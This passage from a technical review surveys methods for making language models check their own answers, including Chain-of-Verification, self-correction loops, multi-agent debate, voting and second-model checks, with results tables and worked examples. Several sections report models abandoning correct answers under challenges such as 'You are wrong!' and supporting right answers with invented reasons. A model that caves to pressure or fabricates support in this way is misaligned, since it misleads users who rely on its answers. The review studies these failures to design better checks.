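3. The model answers those questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model rewrites the draft using these answers. Trump stays on the list, and Clinton and Bloomberg come off it.

The method depends on the short questions being easier than the original request. When Llama 65B answered list questions of this kind, only about 17% of its entries were right, but when asked about the entries one at a time, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. The list question requires the model to find people born in a given place, whereas the check question names the person and asks only for the birthplace.

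### Hiding the draft from the checker

The researchers tried four versions, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers the check questions.

| Version | How the model answers the check questions |
|---|---|
| Joint | It writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view |
| Two-step | It answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft |
| Factored | It answers each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other questions |
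| Factor-and-revise | As in the factored version, but a further prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft before the rewrite |

A checker that can see the draft tends to repeat the draft's errors. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B changed its first choice 13.1% of the time when it could see that choice and 32.5% when it could not, averaged over several kinds of advice from a supposed second model. Some of the extra changes were random variation, and a change isn't always an improvement, but a checker that rarely changes the draft can't correct many errors.

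A yes/no question such as "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" also contains the draft's claim, which can lead the model to agree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues show examples in which ChatGPT agreed with a false statement but gave the right fact when asked an open question. On one set of list questions, precision (the share of entries in the final lists that were right) was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, both kinds of question scored 0.15, perhaps because the draft was in the model's context anyway.

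### Results on Llama 65B

Llama 65B is a 2023 model without instruction training, so the researchers gave it worked examples of each step. They tested it on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", whose correct answers came from the Wikidata database. The table gives averages per answer.

| Version | Right entries | Wrong entries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
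| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The two-step version more than doubled precision. It cut wrong entries by about 77%, but it also cut right entries by about 36%, which is more than the relatively small loss Dhuliawala and colleagues describe. The difference between the two rates, a summary score called Youden's J, is roughly 0.41. The loss of right entries is close to what one would expect if the model gets about 30% of the check questions wrong. The typical answer shrank from three or four entries to one, and almost two thirds of the remaining entries were still wrong.

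With only 56 questions, these averages amount to about 33 right entries before the check and 21 after it. The two-step and factored versions differ by about six wrong entries in total, too few to rank them.

On harder lists, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam, hiding the draft mainly protected the right entries. The joint version reduced them from 0.55 to 0.30 per answer and the factored version only to 0.52, while both removed around 60% of the wrong ones. (The paper's figures for the two-step version on this set contradict each other. Its counts imply a precision of 0.49, but the reported precision is 0.21.)

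The method also improved biographies. An automatic fact-checker with access to retrieved text found support for 55.9% of the facts in the drafts, 63.7% after the factored version and 71.4% after factor-and-revise. Factor-and-revise reduced the number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that it cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported facts only from 9.3 to 8.8. The factored version kept fewer supported facts, about 7.5, so comparing each answer with the draft in a separate prompt seems to have prevented needless deletions.

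This takes many model calls. For a text with s sentences and f facts, the researchers put the worst case at 1 + s + 2f calls, or 41 for eight sentences and 16 facts. SelfCheckGPT needs a similar number when it uses four extra versions of the passage. On biographies drafted by GPT-3, Chain-of-Verification raised the share of supported facts from 45.3% to 68.6%, with nine facts remaining per biography. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT reached about 61%, with only six remaining.

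### How the right answer leaked into early results

Chain-of-Verification uses specific questions to check a draft, while other methods prompt the model for general criticism. In Self-Refine (2023), the model writes an answer, comments on it, rewrites it and repeats the process. Several early papers reported large gains from such loops.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on the experimenters knowing the right answer. The programs compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. A review could therefore never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. A deployed scaffold has no answer key, so the model has to decide whether to change its answer.

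Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the answer key. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model had to answer without consulting any sources. The table gives accuracy.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
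| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26% | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49% | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Random guessing could produce most of the CommonsenseQA gain. Each question has five options. Suppose a program picks an untried option at random whenever the key marks an answer wrong, and does this at most twice per question. It would correct half of the errors on average, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 with the key reached 89.7%.

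Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by half. The wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards a wrong option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and none raised accuracy above that of the models' first answers.

A weak first prompt can also make revision look more useful than it is. In one Self-Refine task, the model must write text that includes a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the instruction to include every concept was clear only in the feedback prompt. When they moved it to the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

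In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar flaws across the literature up to May 2024. They concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model improving its own answers on general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for the lists in Chain-of-Verification, because the model can check each entry separately, and checking an entry is easier than writing the list. A single short answer can't be split up this way. If the model has just given the wrong year for a treaty, the obvious check question is the original question.

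### Finding an error and repairing it

According to Kamoi and colleagues, models can usually fix an answer when they receive reliable criticism, but they struggle to produce that criticism themselves.

However, models can sometimes correct errors they haven't detected. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% when it revised its answers. It presumably corrected some by solving the problem again. When the researchers gave each model its own guesses about where the error was, Claude's correction rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's fell from 26.8% to 15.5%. The guesses may have pointed to the wrong place. DeepSeek, the strongest model tested with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because the few it made were the hardest to correct.

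As with conflicts between whole answers, a scaffold against confabulation can avoid the repair problem by deleting a doubtful claim or declining to answer.

A model also has more to check against when it reviews its reasoning than when it reviews its recall. It can redo a calculation or test a solution against the conditions in the question, but it can't recompute a half-remembered date. A second attempt at the date draws on the same memory, so it can help only if asking a different question retrieves something the first did not.

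### Revision in newer models

Current models revise their answers with mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revising an answer once lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

Zhang explains the pattern with a formula. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

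change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 86% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose a lot because it had few right answers to begin with. At the larger model's rates, revision lowers accuracy when more than about 87% of the first answers are right. A more accurate model therefore needs a more reliable checker to avoid losing accuracy. The smaller model's starting score is also far below its usual score on GSM8K,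 so revision may partly have made up for a poor first prompt, as in Self-Refine.

Zhang also tested five revision prompts on 11 models using BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while prompts that more strongly encouraged the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results by choosing tasks that suit revision. One task was to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check by substitution. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. On a broad reasoning test, revision helped more in the parts where other models had rated the answers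 easier to verify.

Revision was much less selective on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but the model changed 63% of the answers it had originally got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one percentage point and lost 27% of its right answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote, so the gains may not come from self-checking itself.

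None of these tests isolates closed-book recall, so the best evidence for self-checking there is still the older work on Llama 65B.

### Abandoning right answers under challenge

A request to check an answer can sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer, whatever it was, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table gives the number of correct answers.

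| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers and corrected only six wrong ones. Claude was steady when asked the same question but gave up 93 right answers when told it was wrong. Neither challenge contains any information about the problem. Developers can't assume that a mild challenge is safe, or that one model's reaction predicts another's. The counts leave out wrong answers that changed to different wrong ones, so they don't show how well a changed answer would work as a signal to abstain.

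*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pressure, two models switched from right answers to wrong ones in 42% and 43% of cases. The same kinds of pressure led them to correct wrong answers in only 12.5% and 14% of cases. Training models to reason at length doesn't remove the problem, since *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that reasoning models dropped right answers after simple questioning.

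Arguments can have the same effect without any social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write short arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the same questions in a new session. After each right answer, the researchers showed the model one of its own arguments without saying who wrote it. With reasoning switched off, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen 3.5 35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers. The rate rose for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when they were told they had written the argument themselves. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

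When a loop asks a model to find problems with its answer, the model may write a plausible objection even if the answer is right. The next step then presents that objection as the model's own considered view.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that models tended to keep a first answer they could see, but that advice against the answer changed the models' confidence more than it should have, and more than supporting advice did. The outcome of a review can therefore depend on how the prompt presents the answer as well as on whether the answer is right. Asking an open question without the draft avoids both effects, because the model sees neither its earlier answer nor any criticism of it.

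### The self-correction blind spot

A model may overlook a mistake in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition the error appeared in the user's message. In the other it appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The blind spot is

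1 − (correction rate in the model's own text ÷ correction rate in the user's text).

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when a simple error was in the user's message and 46.2% of the time when the same error was in its own reply. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 49%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Most reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

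Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. (By contrast, *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to question their own answers before they decide whether to reply.)

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, which are often ones the model would never make and can easily correct, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their real mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made, presented as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the presentation alone could therefore recover only that small share. The main experiments also contain only wrong answers, so they can't show how often "Wait" would cause a model to abandon a right one.

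### Preference for one's own output

A model that judges its own text too leniently will pass errors that an impartial checker would catch. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this leniency with criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. Using only outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often each of 12 models wrongly passed its own outputs and those of unrelated models.

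On code, most of the models wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% right overall, so its ratio compares rare errors. On simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

This leniency may come from repeating a mistake rather than from favouritism. A model that misreads a specification can write the wrong program and then approve it because of the same misreading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that early studies did not separate bias from quality, since a model that writes better than its rivals is right to prefer its own work. A reanalysis published in October, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable preference for a model's own text over that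 of other models. Repeated mistakes and favouritism would both weaken a self-check, because either can lead the model to accept its own errors.

### Checking from memory and checking against sources

In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers the checking questions from the same memory it used to write the draft. Huang's 2026 review of training-free methods lists this as the method's main limitation. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, it can include that person in a list of politicians born there and then confirm the entry. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the same reason for adding document retrieval to the method.

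On the original biography test, Perplexity, a system that searches the web, scored lower overall than Llama 65B with factor-and-revise (61.6 against 71.4). But it did better on very rare facts, where a model's memory is not enough.

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that revision works when the model has reliable outside feedback. CRITIC, which lets the model consult a search engine or run code before it revises, improved answers with those tools. The survey lists the version without them among the negative results, including on closed-book HotpotQA.

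Some of the gain from checking a draft with search may come from the search itself. RARR, another method in the survey, writes its draft from memory and searches only afterwards. A system that searched before writing might make fewer errors in the first place. To find out whether the check adds anything, a developer would need to give the first draft the same access to search.

Search results can also mislead. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. An answer that copies the name is out of date, but it would pass a check against that passage.

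### When a self-check adds information

The second pass has to do something the first did not, such as asking an easier question, approaching the fact from another direction, testing an answer against explicit conditions, or consulting an outside source. Telling the model to "review your answer" does not guarantee any of these. The model should also answer without seeing the draft, and the scaffold should change the draft only when it finds a specific conflict, because revising out of general doubt often introduces more errors than it fixes.

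The following procedure applies these conditions to a factual list or a short text. It follows factor-and-revise, except that code deletes doubtful claims instead of the model rewriting the draft. No study has tested this exact combination.

1. Write the draft with the best available prompt, including every instruction that the checker will apply. If search is available, use it here too.
2. In a second call, split the draft into separate claims and turn each into an open question that leaves out the claimed fact. For the entry "Michael Bloomberg" in a list of politicians born in New York, ask "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?"
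3. Answer each question in a new session that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. Allow "I don't know", and attach search results if possible.
4. In another call, compare each claim with its answer and label the pair as agreeing, conflicting or unanswered.
5. Let code keep the claims that agree and delete those that conflict. Decide in advance whether to keep unanswered claims, according to what an error costs.
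6. Run the whole procedure on drafts with known errors and known correct claims. Count how many of each it deletes, and compare the result with a consistency check that uses the same number of calls.

If a claim can't be turned into a different question, as with a single date, step 3 repeats the original question. The procedure is then an ordinary consistency check unless the model can look up the answer.

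## Debate, assigned roles and second models

Some scaffolds go beyond self-checking and try to add a second viewpoint, by prompting one model to take several sides or by using another model. Most of the research is on multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question and respond to one another. Each agent is a model with its own prompt and record of the conversation, so the agents can all be copies of one model.

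### What each call sees

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that names Hera as the Greek god of marriage. Hera is the goddess of marriage, and the god is Hymenaeus. The table shows how four designs would handle the question "Who is the Greek god of marriage?"

| Design | Calls | What each call sees |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues several views | One | The question, with an instruction to argue for several answers before choosing one |
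| One model plays different roles | At least three | An "angel" sees the question and answers "Hera". A "devil" sees the question and that answer, with an instruction to disagree. A judge sees both sides and decides |
| Copies debate over rounds | Six, for three copies and two rounds | In round one, each copy sees only the question. In round two, it also sees the other copies' answers and can change its own. Code then takes a vote |
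| One model cross-examines another | Varies, often ten or more | The examiner sees the claim about Hera and writes questions. The other model sees its claim and the questions. The examiner sees the replies, can ask more, and gives a verdict |

The single-call design uses the least compute, but the model writes each argument with the earlier ones in its context, so the views are hardly independent. Roles can differ in the information they have as well as in attitude. In a setup from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an evidence reader can use a supporting text, while a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer may have to rely on the discussion.

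In cross-examination, an examiner questions a model about its claim and looks for contradictions. The examiner can be a different model or the same model with another prompt. In the example, the examiner asked directly who the god of marriage was, and the model named Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the claim about Hera.

### The early results

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. They tested factual accuracy on biographies of 524 computer scientists and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The table gives scores in percent.

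| Test | One answer | Self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | Not tested | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | Not tested | 71.1 |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

Every test except the biographies had only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues left voting out of the factual tests because they thought the answers were hard to compare, but votes on multiple-choice questions would have been easy to count.

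The biography score also misses many confabulations. ChatGPT checked whether each biography was consistent with a list of known facts, so an invented award did not lower the score unless it contradicted something on the list. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Cohen and colleagues measured something closer to error capture. They took 1,000 closed-book questions from each of four test sets and had ChatGPT cross-examine its own answers three times. They rejected an answer if at least two examinations went against it. They report precision and recall, which can be combined with ChatGPT's accuracy to estimate retention and Youden's J.

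| Test set and method | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, cross-examination | 81% | 96% | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, permission to say "I don't know" | 67% | 79% | 0.46 |
| TriviaQA, "Are you sure?" | 18% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Natural Questions, cross-examination | 76% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Natural Questions, permission to say "I don't know" | 61% | 68% | 0.29 |
| Natural Questions, "Are you sure?" | 29% | 96% | 0.25 |

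These are strong results for a method that doesn't look anything up. But ChatGPT asked an average of seven questions per examination, or about 20 over three examinations, while the alternatives took one or two calls. Cohen and colleagues did not compare cross-examination with a consistency check that used as much compute.

Repetition may also explain some of the gain attributed to follow-up questions. With GPT-3 on Natural Questions, F1 was 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 comes from three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, the follow-ups added only 0.2 points.

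Cross-examination can miss a false claim when the model gives other false answers that support it, as happened in most of the failures they examined. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex, which describes a cube.

### Debate against voting at the same cost

A debate generates several answers, so it might do better than a single answer even if the discussion adds nothing. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate methods with voting and other prompting methods, using GPT-3.5 on seven test sets, and found that debate did not reliably do better. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (ICLR Blogposts) reached a similar conclusion about five debate frameworks on nine test sets.

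Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They compared a vote among five copies of a model before any discussion with the result after debate. Averaged over seven test sets, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.1% with one answer, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also needed fewer model calls. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead came entirely from the two mathematics sets. On the other five, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%.

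*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest comparison in which debate and voting generated the same number of answers. It tested 23 open models with up to 109 billion parameters. Either three copies of a model debated over three rounds, or the model answered nine times independently and code counted the votes. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
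|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points but had no advantage over voting. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each copy of the model has to read the others' replies. Long debates can also outgrow the model's context window. In the first runs, this left some final answers empty and caused nearly all of debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting.

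Results with newer models are similar. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested debate and two other ways of organising agents with Qwen3.5 9B. On six test sets where every agent saw the same information, none of the three beat a vote that used the same amount of compute.

A few results slightly favour debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a small average advantage, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a vote weighted by what happened in the debate scored 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% for a plain vote. Those scores fit the 198-question version of GPQA, where the difference would be three questions.

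### Why discussion adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how a copy updates its beliefs. Suppose a copy puts 6 of its 10 units of belief on the right answer. It then reads five answers, including its own, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds one unit of belief for each. On average, it adds three units to the right answer and two to wrong ones, so its belief in the right answer becomes

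(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%,

the same as before. Individual debates move towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays put. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. A rival theory, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reviews, gives conditions under which debate can beat voting. Ferreira and colleagues found that helpful changes of answer were more common than harmful ones (7.6% of cases against 4.0%), so right answers were somewhat more persuasive. But voting did at least as well as debate with the same number of calls.

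When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. The copies often reach the right answer at some point, but debate alone does not reliably identify it.

Social pressure makes it harder for debate to correct errors. Du and colleagues found that debating copies of a model almost always ended up agreeing, sometimes on a wrong answer that they confidently affirmed. On difficult science questions in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, confident but wrong agents outvoted the only one that was right. Removing low-confidence answers isn't a safe fix because, as *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) points out, unreliable confidence scores can make blind conformity worse. A fluent argument can also mislead a model without a majority behind it, as Nikeghbal and colleagues found when they showed models arguments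 for wrong answers that the models themselves had written.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that agents competing to win produced misleading messages, while agents seeking consensus filtered out informative disagreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussing ethical cases retained 79% of the critical facts after one round and 47% after three.

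Losing the disagreement is a serious problem for a scaffold that can decline to answer, because a consistency check relies on disagreement as its warning sign. A developer who uses debate should therefore save the first answers and compare them before the agents see each other's replies. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, found a similar benefit in debates that draw on a shared store of facts. When the store passed on contradictory facts instead of resolving the conflict, planted false information succeeded on 7 of 122 items, down from 22.

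### Assigned roles

Giving copies of a model different roles seems an easy way to vary their answers. Du and colleagues had the copies act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, which raised MMLU accuracy from 71.1% to 74.2%, a gain of only about three questions in 100. Choi and colleagues used roles such as doctor and psychologist on medical questions and got 84.2% from debate and 82.4% from a vote.

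Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered debate accuracy by 4.2 points on MMLU and 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. More varied personas recovered part of the loss, so variety did not cause it. The drop was smaller for stronger models. The personas were also deliberately odd (one was a Zen master who speaks in koans), so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of a plain instruction to act as a fact-checker.

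An agent assigned to disagree can do harm when the first answer is right. In the tests by Smit and colleagues, the angel-and-devil design's final answers were less accurate on average than the angel's first answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that cooperative debate consistently did better than adversarial debate.

Smit and colleagues then told agents to "agree with the other agents X% of the time". At 90%, the angel-and-devil design went from the worst method to the best on MedQA, though a devil that agrees that often adds little opposition. They had chosen 90% using 376 questions from the same test set, so the final score is partly based on questions used to choose the setting. On arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead intuition, more disagreement worked better, so no single level suits every task.

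### How often different models share an error

Using different models should help more than using different characters, but models learn from much of the same text. If every pair of numerical estimates has errors with correlation r, averaging N of them is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured r on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Between different models r was 0.591, so 30 answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Between answers from the same model r was 0.906, and the formula gives 1.10. Switching models helps, but far less than the number of answers suggests.

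Models' forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

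*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Better models may therefore be less able to catch each other's errors. Choosing a second model from another developer is sensible but may not help, since the small models in the Fermi test were no more alike within a family than across families.

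These correlations probably overstate the problem for names and dates. Two models that are wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but two models that invent a birthday can give any of hundreds of dates. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated errors of a Qwen model and those of a larger Llama model. A second model can catch many errors that resampling the first would miss, although Llama's greater size may explain some of that benefit.

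### Accuracy and fabrication can move apart

*The Confident Liar* (2026) notes that most debate studies score only the final answer. A system can choose the right option and still support it with invented reasons.

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, scored both. They ran four models on three medical tasks, each time comparing a single model with a panel of specialists, a debate and a layered system in which copies refined each other's answers. Another model split each explanation into claims and checked them.

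The multi-agent systems had a higher task score in 23 of 36 comparisons. The hallucination rate clearly changed in 12, falling in four and rising in eight. About two such changes would be expected by chance. All four decreases occurred with GPT-5.4-mini. On exam questions, a panel lowered that model's share of hallucinated claims from 15.3% to 13.1%, while debate raised the share for Llama 3.2 3B from 29.7% to 35.1%.

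For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the panel reduced the share of claims that the references contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that the references could neither support nor refute from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of these unverifiable claims may be true, so their share is an upper limit on fabrication.

The biography test by Ferreira and colleagues also suggests that debate does little against fabrication. Of the claims that the judges could verify, 54.6% were right with one agent and 55.6% with debate. When the claims from nine independent biographies were pooled, 64.6% were right, but that isn't the precision of any single biography a user would receive. The highest score without debate, 87.3%, came from a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, partly because it declined to write about unfamiliar people.

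### When a different model is worth its cost

If one model is clearly stronger than the others, it is worth trying alone first. Jang and colleagues kept the drafts from a group of Llama 3.2 3B agents and had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer. The share of contradicted claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, but it was 4.2% when GPT-5.4-mini worked alone, so the group's drafts added cost without reducing these errors.

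Models help each other more when they are of similar strength. In some of the mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, pooling answers raised accuracy at least 10 points above the best member's single answer. Part of that gain comes from having nine votes instead of one. Across the 80 three-model teams, a plain vote beat debate by about one point on average.

Extra agents are also useful when they have different information. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* found that groups of agents did better than a vote when they divided up documents that were too long for any one agent to read in full.

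The simplest way to use a second model against confabulation is to have it answer the same question without seeing the first answer, and to decline to answer if the two conflict. In a hypothetical example, 100 answers have passed a consistency check, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The second model's answers match 72 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones, and only matching answers are released. This withholds 18 right answers to remove 9 errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than twice the reward for a right answer, before counting the cost of the calls. If the second model repeated five of the errors, only five would be removed, and the penalty would have to be more than 3.6 times the reward.

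## What to do with a doubtful answer

When a scaffold finds a reason to doubt an answer, it can withhold the answer, flag it, make it less specific, delete the doubtful part, search for evidence, ask the user for information, or pass the question to a person.

### Choosing an action

Suppose an event organiser asks a model for a short biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) includes one written by GPT-4, which covers his work for The Globe and Mail and gives his birth date as July 30, 1942, and his birthplace as Toronto. Now suppose a consistency check casts doubt only on the birth date.

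| Action | What the organiser receives | When it is preferable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | "I can't give a reliable biography" | Errors are costly and there is no better source | The correct facts are lost too |
| Flag | The whole biography, with a note that the birth date is uncertain | The reader can check the date | The reader may ignore the note or distrust everything |
| Be less specific | "Born in the early 1940s" | The broader claim is still useful and more likely to be right | It doesn't help someone who needs the exact date |
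| Delete the claim | The biography without a birth date | The rest makes sense without it | The reader may not notice the gap |
| Search | A date from a published profile | The fact is on record and searching is cheap | The page may be wrong or about someone else |
| Ask the user | "Do you have his official biography?" | The user has the missing information, or the question is ambiguous | It interrupts the user, who may not know |
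| Pass to a person | A date that an editor has confirmed | An error would be serious and the person has better information | It is slow and expensive |

A hypothetical example shows how scoring affects the choice between an exact date and a vaguer answer. The model's exact date is 60% likely to be right. A right date earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a correct but vaguer answer earns 0.4.

| Action | Right | Wrong | Cost of the action | Expected score |
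|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the exact date | 60% | 40% | 0 | −0.60 |
| Withhold the date | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Give "the early 1940s" | 95% | 5% | 0 | +0.23 |
| Search (finds nothing 10% of the time) | 85% | 5% | 0.1 | +0.60 |
| Ask an editor | 98% | 2% | 0.5 | +0.42 |

Searching scores highest here, but asking the editor is better if a wrong date loses more than 9 points. A flag has no fixed score because its value depends on what the reader does with it.

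### Withholding answers and passing them to a person

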